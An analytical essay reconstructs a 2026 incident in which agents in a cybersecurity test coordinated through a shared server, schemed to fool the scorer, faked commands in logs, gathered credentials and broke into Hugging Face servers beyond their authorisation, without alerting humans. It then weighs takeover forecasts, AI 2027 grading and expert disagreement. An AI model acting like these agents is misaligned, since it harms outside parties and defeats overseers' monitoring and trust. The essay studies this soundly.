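The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software with a particular flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, known as a flag, which proves that it got in. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, some for days, and meant to keep them apart from each other and off the open internet. But they all fetched software from the same internal server, and on 8 July some began using that server to leave messages for the others.

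Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed. The three, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking in. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that an automated scorer would read their records and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer.

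On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed online. About 700 agents later took part in an attack on the company. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to get around, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

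### Alarm and denial

In the circular reading, the agents attacked Hugging Face because they seek power, and the attack shows that they seek power. The first half alone is a harmless self-evidencing explanation. The argument becomes circular when someone uses the supposed drive for power to dismiss other explanations, for example by insisting that the test score was only a pretext.

The most alarmed people made better arguments than this. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing it with the typical cheating of six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test to make its code pass. In July, large numbers of agents worked together for several days on more ambitious and more deceptive projects. She thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to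 maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company, and that this operation could then recruit newer models and gradually take control of the company.

Her comparison isn't circular, because it doesn't assume that a takeover is coming. But "more than 50% of the way" is not a probability, and nobody can locate the halfway point without knowing how much remains. The later steps depend on her expectation of extremely rapid progress. She says she "continues" to hold that expectation, so the incident can't be the only reason for it.

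80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* has the subtitle "we are losing control of AI agents". In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Casey Newton criticised people who downplayed the incident. He called the continuing revelations about OpenAI's models "the stuff of sci-fi".

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, rejects the talk of machines going rogue. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she calls it "a story about OpenAI's lack of responsibility". She argues that crediting the models with autonomy or intent suits OpenAI because it excuses the company and makes its products look powerful. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune went further in its heading, claiming that the AI didn't know it was hacking.

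Denying that the break-in is evidence for AI takeover also becomes circular if someone classes everything an agent does as mere task completion. The agents' written reasoning contradicts that classification. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised the attack as out of scope and joined anyway.

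### Pursuit of a test score

If the agents were after a passing score, those with tasks they couldn't solve should have caused most of the trouble. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. A general desire for power would not depend so heavily on how hard the task was. This is strong evidence that the agents were after a passing score, partly because nobody had to interpret an agent's motives to obtain it.

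We would also expect training to have rewarded cheating, and OpenAI found that it had. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received a reward. After the break-in, OpenAI searched its records and found that such cheating had increased during the training of the main model involved.

The agents' reasoning supports the same conclusion. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave during the hour when most of them joined the attack. An agent could have more than one reason.

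| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of them, and solutions or records were the main reason for about 30. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the test was scored. One of the leading agents apparently lost interest in Hugging Face after other agents found no link between the company's systems and the test, although that agent's record ends soon afterwards.

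The third row is the most relevant to takeover. Agents that only had to pass a test collected credentials in case they were useful, as instrumental convergence predicts. Score-seeking could therefore explain their behavior without their wanting power for its own sake, but it is compatible with their seeking power as a means, which they did on a small scale.

### Who read the transcripts

The evidence about motives is weaker because it relies on a model that also took part in the attack. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word-pieces long, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Copies of Sol made up about 5% of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues warn that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and that they couldn't rule out deliberate deception. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's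 code under a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

This matters because the same process produced one of the most reassuring findings. An agent trying to escape human control should have tried to deceive people, but the searches found only rare and weak signs of this. Suppose agents with that aim would leave clear plans to deceive people 80% of the time, and other agents never would. If a reliable reader found no such plans, the likelihood ratio for that aim would be 0.2. If the reader missed half of the plans, the ratio would be 0.6, and the same result would be much less reassuring.

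Agents also tampered with the records. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The faked commands that investigators found were small, obvious trials, and the agents said they meant to fool the scorer. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors, while Wijk and colleagues report that faked output did appear in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the two sets of logs differ, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

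The two reports are not fully independent, because both rely on OpenAI's data and OpenAI used the outside investigation in its own analysis. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the outside report, though the investigators say that, apart from the removals they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on LessWrong, where *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* also appeared, objected to OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms".

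The terms Wijk and colleagues agreed to also left out the questions that matter most for a takeover forecast. They did not cover whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry should address both. OpenAI has since answered part of the second question itself, but neither report establishes how far the agents would have gone.

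### Faulty containment

If poor containment was to blame, there should be records of earlier escapes and missed warnings, and there are many of both. Agents had been leaving one another messages on the shared server since May, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. After a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked the server offline, and the next day OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI closed that opening and resumed testing on 7 July, but within a day the agents were exchanging messages again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

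OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. When it later reran the test with the instructions and software that its customers use, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of up to 100 or more. The figure is preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in reporting a large drop, but the result suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting.

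Khlaaf is therefore right about the engineering, but the containment failure explains only how the attack was possible, not why the agents carried it out. Better containment could have prevented it whether they sought a score, sought power or had no real aim.

### Agents copying agents

Early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part in the attack. After one of them confirmed a way to read Hugging Face's files, the share rose above 90% within hours, as would be expected if agents were following one another. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

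OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool. OpenAI thinks the models generalised from this to using improvised channels, and that training then rewarded some of that use too. Restraint could spread in the same way. When one agent asked whether it should email a dataset's owner to request access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent complied. Another agent decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it.

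About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model, which OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent, and they were reading one another's messages. The 700 attackers therefore didn't make 700 independent decisions. Their number is good evidence of how quickly such behaviour can spread, but much weaker evidence of how common it is among AI systems in general.

### What people had predicted

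From evidence already available in June, someone could have forecast, without any theory of takeover, that persistent agents with impossible tasks would look for a way to cheat. OpenAI points to its own work from a decade ago on AI systems that game their tests. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. ExploitGym's creators had estimated that 30–40% of its targets might be impossible to break into as intended. The theory of instrumental convergence also deserves some credit, because its supporters had said long before July that AI systems would gather resources as a means to other ends.

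Other details fit the takeover story only in hindsight. Cotra lists five things she got wrong before the investigation: the number of agents, the amount of messaging, their goal, their willingness to help one another, and their efforts to alter records. Listing them keeps her from later treating these details as things she had predicted.

Accounts of the agents' goal are a good example. In July, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the model had broken in to steal the answers, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* gave a similar account. In August, Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were more interested in the scorer. Anyone who thought both accounts confirmed a forecast of takeover equally well can't claim to have predicted either.

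Some agents also risked ending their own runs so that others could learn from the result. A simple theory of self-preservation predicts that they would avoid this risk. A supporter of the theory could answer that the agents cared more about the group than about themselves, but if selfish behavior would also have counted as support, the agents' generosity is not evidence for the theory.

The break-in also wasn't a treacherous turn, because the agents misbehaved openly while OpenAI could still shut them down, and it did. Cotra replies that the agents "easily could have" been stealthier if they had been trying to fool people. She may be right, but that is a claim about what they might have done, and it needs a separate test.

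### Counting the year's incidents

People often cite the break-in as one of a series of incidents, and those at OpenAI are closely connected. The agents that returned to the message board in July had been trained while the earlier boards were in use. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator control of the shared server, using keys and code that the earlier agents had left there. The second model's use of those keys and code is some new evidence, but its success depended on the first incident.

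Platformer quotes a Reuters report that one agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's constraints. The notes are more consistent with a lasting aim than most of what investigators found on the message board. But Reuters' sources were unnamed, and Reuters couldn't establish whether the notes were connected with the break-in.

Meta and Google also disclosed incidents, both in tests run by the same outside partner, Irregular. The companies trained their models separately, so the two cases are partly independent evidence that different models will exploit an opening. They are much weaker evidence that openings are common, because one mistake by Irregular could account for both. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI called the incidents involving Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute separate from its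 own. That rules out a single chain of events, but not a shared weakness in how companies test their models.

The number of known incidents can also rise because people are looking harder. OpenAI found further cases of cheating when it searched old training records after July. Those cases are real, but a graph of incidents by date of disclosure would make them look like a sudden increase.

### Near misses

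A near miss is an event that could have become a catastrophe but didn't. The yearly risk has two parts:

yearly risk = chance of a near miss in a year × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe

Every harmless near miss raises the first part and lowers the second. Suppose the water behind a dam comes dangerously close to the top in some years. Before looking at ten years of records, an engineer guesses that this has a one in two chance of happening in any given year, and a one in ten chance of ending in a flood when it does. If the records show *n* such years, all harmless, a standard rule for updating these guesses gives (*n* + 1)/12 for the first part and 1/(*n* + 10) for the second.

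| Near misses in ten years | Chance of one next year | Chance that it causes a flood | Yearly risk of a flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 33% | 7.7% | 2.6% |
| 9 | 83% | 5.3% | 4.4% |

The engineer should worry more after nine near misses than after none, because near misses are evidently common. But she would be wrong to think each harmless one makes the next more likely to cause a flood. An owner who points out that every near miss has ended well makes the opposite mistake, because he considers only the third column.

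Applying this to AI takes more care, because calling the break-in a near miss for takeover already assumes that it had a fair chance of becoming one, and that chance is what is in dispute. For Hugging Face, it was more than a near miss, since the agents did break in. Counting the 700 attackers as 700 near misses would also mean counting 700 outcomes without a takeover, which would make the chance of catastrophe per near miss look tiny.

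Luck may also be part of the reason the break-in ended harmlessly. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators' AI model identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

The table also assumes that conditions stay the same. If the dam is getting weaker every year, old near misses are weaker evidence about the next one. This is the strongest part of Cotra's case, since more capable agents might turn a similar opening into something much worse. The July incident alone can't show a trend, so to find out how much worse, researchers would have to test what newer models can do and whether they would do it.

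### What the break-in supports by itself

Someone who thinks AI takeover is impossible still has good reason to worry about the break-in. The agents pursued a goal OpenAI hadn't intended, and most continued after recognising they had no permission. OpenAI calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". A company that gives similar agents an impossible task and a way onto the internet should expect some of them to attack outsiders, whatever deeper aims they have, if any.

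Developers also can't rely on agents to report one another. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. One reasoned that it wasn't its task to report exposed credentials.

The case for better containment doesn't depend on a forecast either. If, without the usual safeguards, 10% of agents would attack outside systems, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 0.1%, or 20 agents in a run of 20,000. Even that few could matter, since in July a single agent set up the message board that about 1,200 agents eventually used.

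## How to test an argument for circular evidence

Anyone can check a forecast of catastrophe for circular evidence by taking seven steps in order. The same steps work on an argument that there is no danger.

1. **Write the forecast as a claim that could be false.** Name the event, how bad it must be to count, and a date. "AI threatens humanity" can never fail, but "AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100" can.
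2. **Trace each item of evidence to its origin.** Follow the citations back to something that a person observed, calculated, assumed or guessed.
3. **Remove the forecast and see which items still stand.** Ask whether someone who had never heard the forecast would accept the same facts, with the same dates and the same interpretation. Set aside the items that fail.
4. **List rival explanations and estimate likelihood ratios.** Rough numbers will do, because the main thing to find out is whether a ratio is close to 1.
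5. **Merge items with one origin.** Do this before multiplying any ratios. Five articles about one experiment count once.
6. **Name an observation that would lower the probability.** If no observation could lower it, none can raise it either.
7. **Check what the forecaster predicted in advance.** A prediction earns most credit when people who rejected the forecast expected something else.

It helps to write the claim down first, because a vague claim tends to change as the evidence comes in.

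### Does AI explain why we see no aliens?

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues, "Where are they?" The galaxy has so many stars that other civilisations seem likely, yet astronomers have searched for about sixty years without finding one. This is called the Fermi paradox. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) proposes that AI destroys civilisations before they can spread. That would make AI the Great Filter, the obstacle in the argument reportedly used in Pisani's missing paper.

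Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, observes that AI is improving much faster than space travel. He expects any civilisation to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than its makers, before it can live on several planets. A single disaster could then finish it, such as a nuclear war that AI weapons set off or a virus that the superintelligence designs. He infers that a typical civilisation sends out radio signals for only 100 to 200 years, and puts this lifetime, *L*, into the Drake equation:

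*N* = *R* × *f*p × *n*e × *f*l × *f*i × *f*c × *L*

*N* is the number of civilisations in the galaxy that we could detect now. *R* is the rate at which stars form, *f*p is the fraction of stars with planets, and *n*e is the number of suitable planets around each of those stars. The next three factors are the fractions of suitable planets that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology. *L* is the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. Garrett takes the product of *R*, *f*p and *n*e as 0.1 and uses the same value, which is optimistic, for the product of the next three factors. *N* is then about 0.01 × *L*. If *L* is 100 to 200 years, that gives one to two civilisations, which present telescopes would probably miss.

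Stated as a claim that could be false, the argument is that AI silences almost every civilisation within two centuries of the civilisation's first radio signals. For humans, that period ends around 2100.

The lifetime of 100 to 200 years comes entirely from Garrett's opinion about AI and space travel on Earth. He assumes that all civilisations follow the same pattern and makes the modest, correct claim that the result is "consistent with" the silence. But he then concludes that the "implied longevity timescales" show how urgently humanity must control AI. That is circular, because nobody would accept those timescales without already accepting that AI is this dangerous. If we remove the forecast, we still have the silence, since telescopes would have found nothing regardless of what anyone thought about AI. We also still have the arguments about AI on Earth, but the search for aliens adds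 no support to them.

The main rival explanation is that life, or intelligent life, is very rare. Garrett excludes it at the start by assuming that other civilisations arise, although he mentions that biologists' values for the uncertain factors are many orders of magnitude below 0.1. If the product of those factors is one in a million, *N* would be only 0.1 even if civilisations lasted a million years.

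In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the lack of signals from alien civilisations seems puzzling only because people put single numbers into the Drake equation instead of ranges. In their invented example, nine conditions must all hold for a civilisation to arise at a star, and the probability of each could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Someone who uses the average of 0.1 for each gets one in a billion, and expects 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars. An empty galaxy then looks practically impossible. But if each probability is equally likely to lie anywhere in its range, about 21% of galaxies are empty, because a few very low values are enough to make civilisations extremely rare.

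Using ranges meant to reflect what scientists know about the real factors, they find a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy, before counting the silence as evidence. The table uses a similar figure, 50%, for "life is rare". The table's other numbers are invented.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of silence | After | After, if surviving AI would usually be visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI destroys civilisations | 10% | 1 | 16% | 4% |
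| Life is rare | 50% | 1 | 78% | 89% |
| Neither | 40% | 0.1 | 6% | 7% |

The fourth column is each prior multiplied by its chance of silence, then divided by the sum of those products, 0.64. The AI hypothesis gains 6 points, all from "neither". "Life is rare" was five times as probable as the AI hypothesis before the silence and still is, because both make silence certain. Even if the silence ruled out "neither" completely, the AI hypothesis would reach only 16.7%.

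The last column allows for a difficulty that Garrett himself raises. A superintelligence that killed its makers could still be around, and he writes that machines would be especially well adapted to spreading through the galaxy, so AI might make civilisations easier to see. If the chance of silence under the AI hypothesis is 0.2, the probability of that hypothesis falls to 4%. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) also objects that a civilisation that survives the dangers of AI should be able to send out at least quiet probes. We might not notice such probes, though, so 0.2 could be too low.

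Garrett could reply that the disaster usually destroys the machines too, but AI would then have to destroy nearly every civilisation. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a filter that stops 99% of civilisations would do little to resolve the paradox. With Garrett's numbers, if 1% of civilisations survived for a million years, the average lifetime would be about 10,000 years and *N* about 100.

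Surviving civilisations may also be hard to detect. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) suggests that rapid technological change leaves only a short period in which we could detect them. If this made silence certain under "neither" as well, observing silence would not change the probabilities of the three hypotheses.

A radio signal from a civilisation thousands of years old would count heavily against Garrett's hypothesis. Finding that life had begun independently on Mars would support it by making "life is rare" less probable, although intelligence could still be rare. The silence can't count as a successful prediction, because people knew about it long before Garrett wrote, and any prior chosen today may already reflect it.

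Sandberg and colleagues calculated how much the silence should change each factor in the Drake equation. It lowered their middle estimate of the fraction of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, depending on the type of search, but lowered that of a civilisation's lifetime by a factor of about two at most. The most uncertain factor changes most, and scientists know least about how life begins. Sandberg and colleagues therefore conclude that the silence is "only very weak evidence" about whether humans will soon go extinct. Their conclusion would change if biologists narrowed the uncertainty about life's origin to less than seven orders of magnitude.

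### A forecast with dates

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is much easier to check than a claim about aliens. It gives dates for the events in a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems automate programming and then AI research, and reach superintelligence during 2027. In one of its two endings, misaligned AI takes over and kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

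Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that he and his co-authors wanted specific hypotheses even where a particular one was unlikely. A story with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has an 11% chance of getting all ten right. It is therefore fairer to grade the predictions one by one, as Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo did in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026).

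| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on a programming benchmark by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was, by October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months, among US companies |

Overall, they estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the other predictions were on schedule. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised that estimate to 70–90%. It also reported a clear miss. In the story, China merged its AI projects into a national effort by the middle of 2026, but this had not happened.

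The authors graded their own predictions and had several choices in how to do it. In February, averaging by category gave 58–66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%. They preferred the lower range because nearly half of the individual predictions were about computing power. They graded one measure, the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, in two ways. Progress was at 66% of the pace on their original published graph, which contained an error, and 104% of the pace in a central version of their model. In August they dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The benchmark in the table had been one of their worst misses, so part of the improvement since February may come from leaving it out.

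Some of the outcomes are also the authors' own estimates. Nobody has directly measured how much AI speeds up AI research, so they estimated it for both the start of the story and the present. In a reply to an outside reviewer on the blog Second Thoughts, one of them explained that the low grade for this item came mostly from a change of mind about its absolute level rather than its rate of growth. None of this suggests cheating. They published their predictions in advance and their grades in a spreadsheet, so a critic can redo the calculations. An outsider who chose the measures before the results were in would still be a better judge.

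Expressing the result as a pace also assumes that a missed prediction means the same events will happen later, when it could be a sign that different events will happen. AI Futures Project calculates, for example, that at 65% of the predicted pace, the rise to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Its method does include asking whether reality is "veering off in a different direction entirely", but AI Futures Project answers that question itself too.

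In August, Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of extrapolating to the automation of programming gave nearly the same date "independently", and he became slightly more confident. The methods use different data (task lengths, the speed-up that AI gives programmers, and company revenue), but he chose the key parameters for all three. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges in a footnote that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. The three estimates are therefore correlated. A better test would be to have three people each set the parameters for one method, without conferring.

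Even perfect grades would be little evidence for one ending over the other. Both endings follow the same story until late 2027, so every prediction graded so far is equally probable under either (a likelihood ratio of 1). Opponents of the forecast may also expect rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can expect high benchmark scores and still think human-level AI is far off, because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards it. It identifies this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, the company Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded.

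The pace of AI progress affects the risk by a given date. Suppose that good grades raise the estimated chance of superintelligence by 2030 from 20% to 40%, and that the chance of AI takeover if superintelligence arrives is 25%. The estimated risk of takeover by 2030 then doubles, from 5% to 10%. But the 25% is a separate estimate, and grades for revenue or programming can't support it.

A forecast can make some testable predictions about whether an AI shares its developers' aims, so a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* went slightly too far in complaining that such claims are "essentially unfalsifiable at the prediction stage". *AI 2027* predicted that 2025 would bring no unprompted incidents in real use as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, and its authors listed the "MechaHitler" chatbot as a possible counterexample. More predictions of this kind would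 test the part of the story that leads to the two endings.

### Failed prophecies

Sceptics argue that warnings about AI will prove wrong because people have predicted the end of the world for centuries and it hasn't happened. Cold Button Issues' *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* responds to a version of this argument by Ryan Briggs, who noted that many people have predicted total upheaval, or the end of the world at the hands of gods, and that as far as we know they have always been wrong.

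This argument isn't circular, because a historian can find out when a preacher expected the end, and see that the day passed, without having any view about AI. But the likelihood ratio is close to one, since a preacher who expected the end in 1844 would have been wrong whether or not AI is dangerous today. His failure is evidence that people predict the end of the world too readily, but it is hardly evidence about AI itself. A sceptic can therefore give little weight to the mere fact that someone is warning of doom, but still has to answer the reasons for the warning.

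Failed prophecies are hard to count because they may not be independent. Suppose a sceptic lists 200 of them. The standard rule that the dam engineer used for her near misses gives the next prophecy a 1/202 chance of coming true, or about 0.5%. But if the 200 preachers were all interpreting the same few religious texts, their prophecies might count as only ten independent cases, and the rule would give 1/12, or about 8%. The answer also depends on which warnings belong on the list. Engineers who warn about particular dams are sometimes right, and a warning about AI that cites test results is somewhat similar to theirs.

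Briggs has also argued that fears about AI closely resemble prophecies of a messiah, restated in modern secular terms. One reader suggested that people facing a real but strange danger would naturally describe it with stories they already knew. If so, we would see the resemblance whether or not the danger was real.

Cold Button Issues replies instead that nobody can live to see a prophecy of extinction come true, so survivors would find that every past prophecy had failed, however good the prophets were. Suppose there have been 20 serious prophecies, and someone thinks it equally likely that each had a 10% chance of being right or that each had a 0.1% chance. Humanity would survive all 20 about 12% of the time in the first case and 98% of the time in the second. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, the probability of the first case falls from 50% to 11%. If it doesn't count, because nobody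 could have observed anything else, the probability stays at 50%.

Philosophers and scientists disagree about which is right. A commenter on the post objected with an example in which someone flips a biased coin many times and, if it ever lands heads, may paint a blue tile red. People who still have a blue tile will on average have seen fewer heads than the coin's bias suggests. Yet each of them should estimate the bias from the flips they saw, because the tile's colour adds no information once they know the flips. By the same reasoning, being alive adds no information once we know which disasters have happened, so the record counts as ordinary evidence. The post's author replied that a person can see a red tile but can't observe being dead. The commenter didn't see why that should change the calculation.

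Sceptics can avoid this dispute by using predictions of disasters that would have left survivors, such as famines and wars. People would still be here to notice if those predictions had come true, so a long record of failed ones would be stronger evidence. A fair record would also have to include the predictions that came true.

Dismissals can also rest on less evidence than they seem to. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how public debate handles risk, examines an editorial in the journal *Nature* that dismissed warnings about AI as "fearmongering narratives". The paper objects that *Nature* had no expertise behind its dismissal comparable to that of the scientists it was criticising, though it doesn't take sides on the danger itself. The editorial also suggested that talk of an all-powerful AI benefits technology companies. That may be true, but companies could profit from a warning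 even if it was correct. Someone who cites the editorial as scientific evidence of safety should look for the research behind it.

### Asking opponents what would change their minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to work out together why they disagreed (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 worried participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. All 22 estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

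Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because the risk had begun to get more attention from politicians and the public, not because of anything the sceptics told them. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

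The organisers also asked for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change participants' estimates for 2100. Participants gave the probability of a "yes" and what their estimate would be after one. The researchers then calculated what the estimate would have to be after a "no", so conservation of expected evidence held automatically. As an example of a useful question, they describe a worried participant whose estimate is 25% and who sees a 20% chance of a reassuring result. That result would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and its absence would raise it to 29.7%.

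One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown without human help. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations. If years of progress passed without these abilities appearing, the worried group would feel reassured. Yet the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

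Part of the reason is that a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%, because otherwise the estimate should already be higher. The two groups also cared about different evidence. The worried group's best questions were mostly about whether researchers could make AI share human aims, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes, which is another reason to doubt that good grades for *AI 2027* will settle the argument about its ending.

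The groups also largely agreed that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, with the median sceptic giving this a 90% chance and the median worried participant 88%. They disagreed about what would follow, and when. The worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years that also included large falls in population or well-being.

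Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both starting points draw on the past and don't depend on a forecast about AI, but neither side had a good way to show which was the better guide. The participants' expectations may also have affected how they interpreted the questions, so two people could agree that an AI had resisted being shut down and still disagree about what the resistance meant. Agreeing in advance on what would count as resistance, and on which harmless explanations to rule out, would reduce that problem.

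For both groups, one highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The researchers think this is mainly because a change of mind among people the forecasters trust would suggest that surprising new evidence had appeared. That is a sensible reason to look for the evidence, but a forecaster who adjusts for the evidence and then for each colleague's response to it counts the same evidence more than once.
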